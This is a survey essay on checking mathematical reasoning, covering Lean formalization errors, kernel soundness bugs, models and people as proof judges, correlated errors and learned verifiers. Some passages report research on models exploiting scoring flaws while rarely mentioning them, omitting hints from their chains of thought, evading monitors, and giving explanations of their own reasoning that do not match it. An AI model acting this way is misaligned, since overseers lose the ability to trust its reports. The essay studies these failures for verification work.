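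Anyone who tried to prove this version would soon discover the mistake, but a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made one on purpose in Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He replaced the equation with a subtraction that has to equal 0. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so 3 + 3 − 20 is 0 and the pair 3 and 3 counts as a solution for 20, as it does for every even number from 6 upward. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true as written, but it isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Karazoupis checked the pair against 999,998 even numbers, and its sum equaled only one of them, 6.

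A paper can come with Lean code even though its main theorem hasn't been checked. Of OpenAI's 722 papers, 290 came with Lean code, and Xena found that in about 38 of these, or about one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena's impression is that the company published some formalizations before they were finished.

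An expert can often compare a formal statement with the original quickly, but some statements depend on a great many definitions. Xena reports that stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The relevant definitions for Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions in this code carefully.

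According to Xena, the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because the theorem claims that its list of groups is complete. If a mistake in a definition had removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. But if a definition were so broad that it let in groups that don't belong, the theorem could still be provable.

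The risk is greatest when a model translates the statements as well as the proofs. Naskrecki's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* treats these as separate tasks. Hales lists Meta's autoformalization of a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks among the milestones of 2026. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read the results. Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the proved results in the algebraic geometry folder were exactly the ones already in Lean's library. Meta had mainly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

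Yin traces problems like these to the source of the specification. In traditional program verification, a person writes the specification that a program has to meet, but in many systems built around language models, the model under test also writes the specification. Yin describes a checker that had passed all 42 of its own test cases but then received the wrong subproblems from the model it was supposed to check. It judged those subproblems correctly, but they were not the ones that needed checking. People can avoid this by keeping control of the statement to be proved. For *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), an AI system wrote the Lean proofs, while a mathematician remained responsible for whether each statement meant what it should.

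### Whether the code compiles, and on which axioms

Lean code proves nothing until someone runs Lean on it. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI system wrote in 11 days, has 13 million lines. When the company asked Xena's author to look at it, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until it compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few readers can repeat this check, so most people who believe such a result rely on a report that someone else ran it.

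Code can also stop compiling as Lean changes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files behind results on its own site. The audit found that two of the files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and that thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

A proof can pass the check only because its author added the conclusion, or something that implies it, as a new axiom. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, and its output also shows whether the proof has a hidden "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. Roughly, they make equivalent statements equal, let users build new types in which related objects are equal, and let users choose an element from any type that has one. Tao warns that a formal proof may be worthless if it adds other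 axioms or contains code that tampers with Lean during the check.

Software can do much of this inspection. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a tool that takes one file with the intended statements and another with the proofs. The tool rechecks every declaration with the kernel, confirms that the proved theorems match the intended statements, and rejects any proof that uses an axiom beyond the standard three.

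The marks that Lean's editor displays beside a proof to indicate success are weaker evidence than a fresh run of the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows these marks beside a nonsensical proof of a few lines. The security company found the bug responsible while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug was in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of strings of text, not in the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

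### Whether the kernel is sound

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited the kernel itself. Ramana Kumar produced it with AI assistance and published it on July 25, 2026. It contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can't be true. In Lean's logic, every other statement follows from False.

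In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains the cause. Lean's users define new types by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. A family tree could be a person with a list of smaller family trees. This definition is nested, because the type it defines appears inside another type, "list". The kernel handles a nested definition by temporarily converting it to a simpler form. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter vanished in the conversion and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put an expression of the wrong type there and use it to derive False.

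In normal use, other parts of Lean would have caught the bad expression first. But a program can send a definition straight to the kernel, and de Moura insists that the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own, since someone trying to cheat would bypass the other parts. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. The fix makes the kernel check the types of these parameters, and a release in August added a check that they behave as parameters.

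Kumar's file also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did check the parameters, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the kernel bug became known. The false proof passed both checkers because the old nanoda wrongly accepted the expression that the kernel never examined. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

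Two independent checkers give very good protection against accidental errors. If each misses one bad proof in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. But this calculation doesn't hold when a person or a model searches for a bad proof that both will accept, because the search can find a proof that exploits a rare bug in each checker.

Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported some. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found. These cases came from a deliberate search for bugs and did not involve false theorems that anyone had believed, but they show that a second checker can help.

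Paulson's other criticism is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle's users can also define complicated types, but Isabelle constructs them outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. The Collatz bug was in the kind of code that this approach keeps out of the kernel. The approach takes a lot of work, however, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though far fewer than some other systems.

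The surest remedy would be a proof that the checker is correct. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced that Lean now includes four additional kernels and a command that checks a project with all of them. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true when one interprets Lean's types as sets. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's code, including the kind that caused the Collatz bug.

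However, the proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent, and Gödel's work gave reason to expect some assumption of this kind. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so an unknown bug in the kernel could in principle have let a flawed proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also introduce errors. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation follows con-leche's method.

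Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche on an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. He adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. He also describes a public collection of 36 checkers for Lean proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* reports that an experimental checker correctly rejected all 49 bad proofs in its tests and accepted 100 of 102 good ones. The two good proofs it refused don't count against its soundness, which requires only that it never accept a bad proof, but 49 correct rejections aren't enough to prove that it never will.

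If several up-to-date kernels have accepted a theorem, it is very unlikely to be false because of a kernel bug, and the bugs of 2026 mattered mainly for proofs built to exploit them. Project size may become the harder problem. De Moura reports that one project already has more than 50 million lines and that checking with outside kernels doesn't yet scale to projects this large.

### A proved theorem and a correct argument

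Lean code can prove a paper's theorem even if the paper's own argument is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. Their mistaken proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on both factors being at least 0. At x = 0 the expression is 1 but the product is −1, so the proof is wrong. When they asked the model GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean code, it returned a correct proof based on the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

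This happens because a model that formalizes a proof usually keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the original argument. When the original argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different proof.

Bastounis and colleagues' most important case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a smooth flow subject to an outside force can break down in a finite time, and published a long paper with Lean code. They found that parts of OpenAI's paper don't match the code. One lemma in the paper estimates how much a certain operation can enlarge a function's derivatives. According to the paper, controlling the first m derivatives of the result requires control of m + 4 derivatives of the original function, but the Lean code proves a weaker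 estimate that requires m + 5. For another step, which involves the fluid's pressure, the code uses a different argument and proves a different estimate, and the two estimates are hard even to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong. The weaker estimate was evidently enough to prove the theorem formally. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger estimate on another problem relies on unverified reasoning. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't show whether the paper is right, because someone would still have to compare the translation with both the code and the original argument.

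They also argue that no AI system could translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every n, as x + y = n does (x = n, y = 0), there is no such smallest number, so r doesn't exist and the remark is meaningless. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation would make r equal to 1 and pass the check. No program can decide, for every equation of this kind, whether r exists, because that is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program eventually stops), which no program can solve.

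The result is correct, but it has little bearing on ordinary papers. People have no general method for these equations either. A careful referee would ask the textbook's author to prove that n exists, and a translation system could require the same proof. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code and in Meta's textbooks are better evidence that current translations are unreliable.

Mathematicians sometimes want only the theorem at first. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed in September that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time stamp, so that they could claim a theorem before writing an explanation that people can follow. It added that the mathematician Buckmaster had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

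### Reasoning that no checker covers

A sound checker needs a formal statement of what makes an answer correct, and for many tasks nobody can write one. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) discusses tasks, such as writing a good essay, that depend on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to spell it out. The paper also points out that without a sound checker, it is easier to mistake a language model for a competent critic. In a number puzzle, simple arithmetic exposes a model's bad criticism, but there is no comparable test for its opinion of an essay.

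People can often formalize reasoning about the world without being able to check its premises. Yin argues that this is why fact-checking and medical diagnosis have no complete checker. A hospital could write formal rules for prescribing drugs, and a program could verify that a prescription follows from the rules and the patient's records. If the records wrongly show that the patient is not allergic to penicillin, the program will pass a valid argument for giving a dangerous drug. The rules can also be wrong, or omit a disease that nobody thought of.

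Decisions also depend on values. More than 3,300 people have endorsed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which warns that AI could harm mathematics. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* describes endorsing it as a political decision, which nobody could derive by strict logical rules from a short list of self-evident axioms. Lean could check that a set of premises implies "I should sign", but people who disagree about the declaration disagree about those premises.

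Many everyday questions combine parts that a program can check with parts that it can't. For a tax return, a program can confirm that the figures add up to the total, but whether a dinner was a business expense depends on what happened there and how the law applies to it.

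## How well models and people find mistakes in reasoning, including their own

When no mechanical checker applies, a person or a model has to read the reasoning and decide whether to accept it. This judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The judge's usefulness depends on how often each mistake happens and on what share of the answers are right.

### Models that check their own answers

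The cheapest way to check a model's answer is to ask the same model to review it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether this improves answers, as many researchers then believed. They had a model answer a question, asked it to look for problems in its answer, and then asked the question again. On 200 school-level word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some of them had used the known answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With the same help, which kept the model from changing correct answers, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% in Huang's experiment.

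*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's checking of its own answers with that of a sound checker. The three tasks were to make 24 from four numbers by arithmetic, to color the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a color, and to plan how to restack blocks. The table gives the share of 100 problems solved on each task.

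| Task | One try | GPT-4 judges its own answers | Up to 15 fresh tries with a sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% |
| Coloring a network | 16% | 2% | 40% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 55% | 68% |

In the last column, GPT-4 got no feedback at all. It answered the same question repeatedly until the checker accepted an answer.

Self-review did so badly at coloring because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and then produced worse ones. In that test its verdicts were still correct 72% of the time, because most of the colorings were wrong. Rejecting every coloring would have been correct 76% of the time.

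Those models are old and were not trained to write long chains of thought. But newer models also benefit from an outside signal. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), a program tested equations as small open models wrote them, and accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points when the program pointed out the failures.

### Errors that seem to be someone else's

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version the error was in the model's own earlier output, and in the other it was in the user's message. Tsui defined the "blind spot" as

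1 − (success rate with the model's own error) / (success rate with the user's error)

The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is the model's own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

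Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the knowledge to correct it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In common collections of example answers, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Models can evidently learn to recover from errors, which counts against LeCun's assumption that they can't.

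However, planted errors may be easier to notice than the ones a model makes itself. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that a model review its work in a fresh session, where the work no longer appears as its own output. Tsui's figures suggest that this would catch some errors but miss most of them.

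People also judge an argument differently when they think it is someone else's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues asked participants to solve short logical problems and give reasons for their answers. The participants then read what they took to be other people's answers and reasons, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers secretly presented a participant's own answer and argument as another person's, and told the participant that they had answered differently. Among those who did not notice the switch, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument.

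They rejected their own wrong arguments more often than their right ones, so the extra scrutiny helped somewhat. But they also rejected some right ones, perhaps partly because they believed they had chosen a different answer. The result closely resembles Tsui's, though the causes may be different. Mercier, one of the researchers, and Dan Sperber have argued that people examine their own reasons lazily because reasoning evolved for discussion, where others will look for the flaws.

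### Models as graders of proofs

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to check against a stored one, so somebody has to read it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should lower the grade by a known number of points. This gave 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalizes large differences much more than small ones.

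Two human experts reached 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Every model stayed below 0.70 even with a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, the best model reached 0.53. Several models were too generous. With the aids, and taking the most common of 16 grades, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave 1.4 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2.

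The test without aids is closer to refereeing, because a referee has no model solution for a new theorem. But the test used only six problems, and the models were weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

In another study, a model graded too harshly. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared grades for the quality of students' solutions. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 87% of the grades, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants on 67%. When the assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistant did, or had penalized the student for omitting steps that the course didn't require.

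So a difference in grades doesn't always mean that one grader missed something. For this reason, *QEDBENCH* (2026) has model judges grade each proof by two standards. One follows the textbook definitions of a particular course, and the other lets the writer leave out steps that a specialist would find trivial.

Models are better at finding mistakes when the system breaks the work into smaller tasks. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 missed the planted flaws when it judged proofs directly, and raised pedantic objections to valid proofs. A system that checked the proofs step by step and then tried to confirm each suspected flaw caught the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones. It rejected the other three because they relied on unstated conventions.

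In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system called OSVerify on a similar idea. It repeatedly splits a solution in half and has a model look for possible errors in the whole and in each piece. A second stage classifies each suspected error separately as imaginary, minor or serious, using the full solution as context. OSVerify repeats these judgments and rejects the solution if it classifies any one error as serious often enough.

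Correct solutions are rare in difficult research, so Nie and colleagues limit how many of them the judge may reject, then try to maximize how many wrong ones it rejects. They used a fairly weak open model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems that are too hard for the judge to solve. On Putnam competition problems, with at most 5% of correct solutions rejected, a vote among 16 of the model's verdicts rejected 38% of wrong solutions. OSVerify rejected 70%, and 90% after training for the second stage. On research problems, the vote rejected 36%, and OSVerify rejected 58% before that training and 62% after it.

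The practical effect depends on the share of solutions that are right. Suppose that this share is p, and that the judge rejects a share r of wrong solutions and a share f of right ones. For each right solution that passes, experts have to read an average of

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

solutions. If one solution in 100 is right and f is 5%, the Putnam figures mean that experts would read about 65 solutions for each right one after voting, 32 after OSVerify and 12 after the trained version. These estimates are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold for rejection on the same solutions that they used for the test. There were also only 50 right Putnam solutions, so a 5% limit allowed the judge to reject only two.

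### Errors that reviewers missed in research papers

When run with stronger models, OSVerify has also found errors in research. Nie and colleagues used it to review 11 of OpenAI's preprints, and in each it found a significant mistake that OpenAI's own models had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed that error.

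Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes another case. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof that two constructions in algebra coincide, and OpenAI's Codex system reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times and raised no objections, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. Liu helped to develop OSVerify, and he and his colleagues chose which cases to report. The cases show that OSVerify can find errors that other reviewers miss, but they don't show how many it misses.

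In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, the study described earlier, human experts checked 29 errors that a model had flagged in AI proofs and confirmed 26 of them. In the other three cases, the proofs were correct. The model had objected that they omitted a case that a longer human proof covered, but the statement to be proved didn't require that case.

Models have also caught mistakes that careful people missed. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated the theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 then audited the results and found mistakes in the translations for 11 papers. They also found that in another seven papers, the published theorem itself was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The researchers checked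 these findings by hand.

### Mathematicians as judges of proofs

Mathematicians don't always agree about whether a proof is valid, even when it is short. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. About a quarter said it was, and the rest said it wasn't. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. When the researchers showed those who had accepted it an objection raised by other mathematicians, most did not change their verdict.

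These mathematicians seem to have thought that the gap didn't matter. If they had simply overlooked it, most would presumably have changed their minds once they saw it. So the study is mainly evidence that mathematicians apply different standards, and weaker evidence of how often they miss errors.

In *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge proofs and interviewed them. The mathematicians sometimes accepted a step after proving it themselves, and sometimes after testing it on an example. Their standards and how they checked a proof depended partly on whether they believed a student or a mathematician had written it.

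People, like models, seem to have difficulty locating errors. In *Proof Validation in Real Analysis* (2005), Alcock and Weber gave 13 students a faulty proof that √n grows without limit. The proof showed that √n always increases with n and concluded that √n therefore has no upper limit. That doesn't follow, because 1 − 1/n also always increases with n but never reaches 1. Only two students rejected the proof for a good reason. After the interviewer pointed to that step, most could see that it was wrong. OSVerify also relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find.

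On this evidence, experts graded better and more consistently than the models in the Olympiad test, but the strongest systems of late 2026 can find errors that expert readers have missed. Nobody has yet tested experts and these newer systems on the same large set of research proofs, with known errors and equal time, so it is too early to rank them overall.

### Whether reasoners can report how they reached a conclusion

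A judge might ask a reasoner what led to an argument instead of examining the argument itself. This would help if people and models could report what caused their conclusions.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson collected evidence that people often can't identify what caused their own behavior. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behavior largely with plausible theories about what would cause it, and that an outside observer could often guess the same explanation.

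In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and sometimes mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Researchers call this choice blindness. Trouche's experiment used the same method with arguments.

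These studies are about preferences, and people may be more accurate about their deliberate reasoning. Someone who has just done a long multiplication on paper can usually say how they did it. But the studies show that a sincere and fluent explanation may have nothing to do with the actual cause of what it explains.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a comparable test on models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, and selected the cases where the hint had evidently led the model to switch to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. They also trained a model in six settings where it could earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do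 so on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

Other work in 2025 helped show when written reasoning is informative. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions without hints, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and justified each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models have trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without written steps. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, so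 the experiments with hints probably make chains of thought look less informative than they are on hard problems.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a close parallel to Nisbett and Wilson's findings. It traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The training text contains many explanations of that method, so the model could describe it without having used it.

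Given these results, when a person or a model describes how they reached a conclusion, that description is weaker evidence that the conclusion is correct. The results matter less when the description is a complete argument. The schoolbook explanation, for example, justifies the answer 95 whatever method produced it.

### How much a second judge adds

A second judge can catch errors that the first one misses, but how much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

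Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and a judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 855 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 97.7% of the accepted answers are right. A second judge with the same rates then reviews the accepted answers.

| Judges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
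| None | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| One | 855 | 20 | 97.7% |
| Two, with independent errors | 812 | 4 | 99.5% |
| Two, where the second passes half of the first's wrong acceptances | 812 | 10 | 98.8% |
| Two, where the second repeats all the first's errors | 855 | 20 | 97.7% |

The second judge can be useless even if neither judge has seen the other's verdict. Suppose 20% of the wrong answers contain an error too subtle for any judge of this kind, and every judge catches the rest. Both judges then pass the same 20%, so the second catches nothing that the first missed.

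Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. If a question has three wrong options and the models choose among them at random, they will agree a third of the time. Many pairs agreed far more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, which limits the benefit of combining the best ones.

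*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, so adding the other 14 made the result worse.

Both studies tested models on answering questions, which is a different task from judging answers. Still, a model that would choose a certain wrong answer itself seems likely to approve it when another model gives it. The 12 AI reviews that missed the error in the Manin constant proof may be an example. If each review had an independent 20% chance of finding the error, all 12 would have missed it only about 7% of the time. The error may simply have been very hard to find, but in either case a dozen approvals give a user little more assurance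 than one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist's account of working with AI agents, points out that a flawed lemma would go unnoticed if both the proposer and the verifier accepted it.

A model that judges answers may also favor its own, but this is hard to measure. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a right one may be biased, or may just find the question hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures favoritism as the difference between how often a judge favors its own bad answers and how often it favors similarly bad answers by another model of about the same ability. Replacing the judge with a different model would remove this favoritism, but not the errors that both models share.

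The long acceptance of Kempe's flawed proof suggests that different people also make the same mistakes. A second judge that makes different mistakes from the first can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes.

### Learned verifiers with statistical guarantees

The only evidence that the judges above are reliable is their record on particular tests. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) ask when a judge trained on examples can have a guarantee of reliability. Their verifiers read a solution step by step and either accept it or identify the first faulty step.

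In the simplest case, the training examples are problems and solutions drawn at random from some source, with the first error marked correctly in each faulty solution. The learner has a list of N candidate verifiers, and Balcan and colleagues assume that one of them is perfect. The learner picks any candidate that makes no mistake on the examples. A candidate that is wrong on a share ε or more of solutions has at most a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of getting through m examples without a mistake. With N candidates, the chance that any bad one gets through is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

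m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this is about 1,700. With a single candidate it is 300, the number of correct answers that bounded a model's error rate at 1% in the first section.

The guarantee covers new solutions from the same source as the training examples. It fails if a model uses the verifier's feedback to revise a solution until it passes. The revised solutions may be unlike the training examples, and the process selects those with errors that the verifier misses.

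Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger verifier. On most problems from the source, it must reject every faulty solution, wherever the solution came from. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the number of examples it needs still grows only with the logarithm of N. But mathematical problems often have many correct solutions, and a learner that sees just one for each problem may need a number of examples roughly proportional to N, which could mean a million examples instead of a couple of thousand. The method that learns from this many examples accepts a step only if every candidate that fits the examples so far would accept it.

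The follow-up, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that examples come from a fixed source. Problems and solutions can arrive in any order, even from a model that adapts to the verifier, and an expert marks the first faulty step after each verdict. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes the verifier makes. A user can also cap how many times it accepts a wrong step, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake. With a cap of zero, the verifier never accepts a wrong step, but it may have to reject a great many right ones while it learns. For some sets of candidates, allowing one more wrong acceptance prevents an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections.

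Such a verifier can turn a weak model into a strong one. Suppose a problem needs ten steps, and a model has a 10% chance of proposing each step correctly. Without a verifier, its chance of getting all ten right is one in ten billion. With a perfect verifier and up to 50 tries at each step, it succeeds 95% of the time. A learned verifier isn't perfect, and the 2026 paper bounds how often the model and verifier together give a wrong solution or give up.

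Both papers assume that the list of candidates includes a perfect verifier. Nobody knows whether this is true of neural networks trained to read research mathematics, so the theorems don't certify systems like OSVerify.

A different guarantee can apply when the judge is a fallible person. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a user who can't follow a model's whole argument but can make small checks on it. Suppose the model gives C as the product of two large matrices, A and B. The user picks a random column of 0s and 1s, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, however the model arrived at C.

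Five such checks, carried out perfectly, would let through a wrong product at most 3.1% of the time. If the user makes a mistake in 1% of checks, that bound rises to about 3.5%, and a right product passes all five checks 95% of the time. More checks would catch more wrong products but would also reject more right ones. The bound applies to each false claim, unlike an average benchmark score, and it holds even if the model is trying to deceive the user. But calculating it requires knowing how likely a check is to expose a false claim, which nobody knows for most arguments in ordinary language.

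## How reliable models and people are on logic problems

Short logic problems have agreed answers and need no specialist knowledge, so they allow a more direct comparison of people and models than research proofs do. Psychologists have given such problems to people for decades, and researchers now give many of the same ones to models.

### Four cards and a rule

Peter Wason devised the best-known of these problems, the selection task, in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule.

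Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break it. The solution is therefore:

- Turn over A, because there may be an odd number on the back.
- Leave K, because the rule doesn't apply to consonants.
- Leave 4, because neither a vowel nor a consonant on the back would break the rule.
- Turn over 7, because there may be a vowel on the back.

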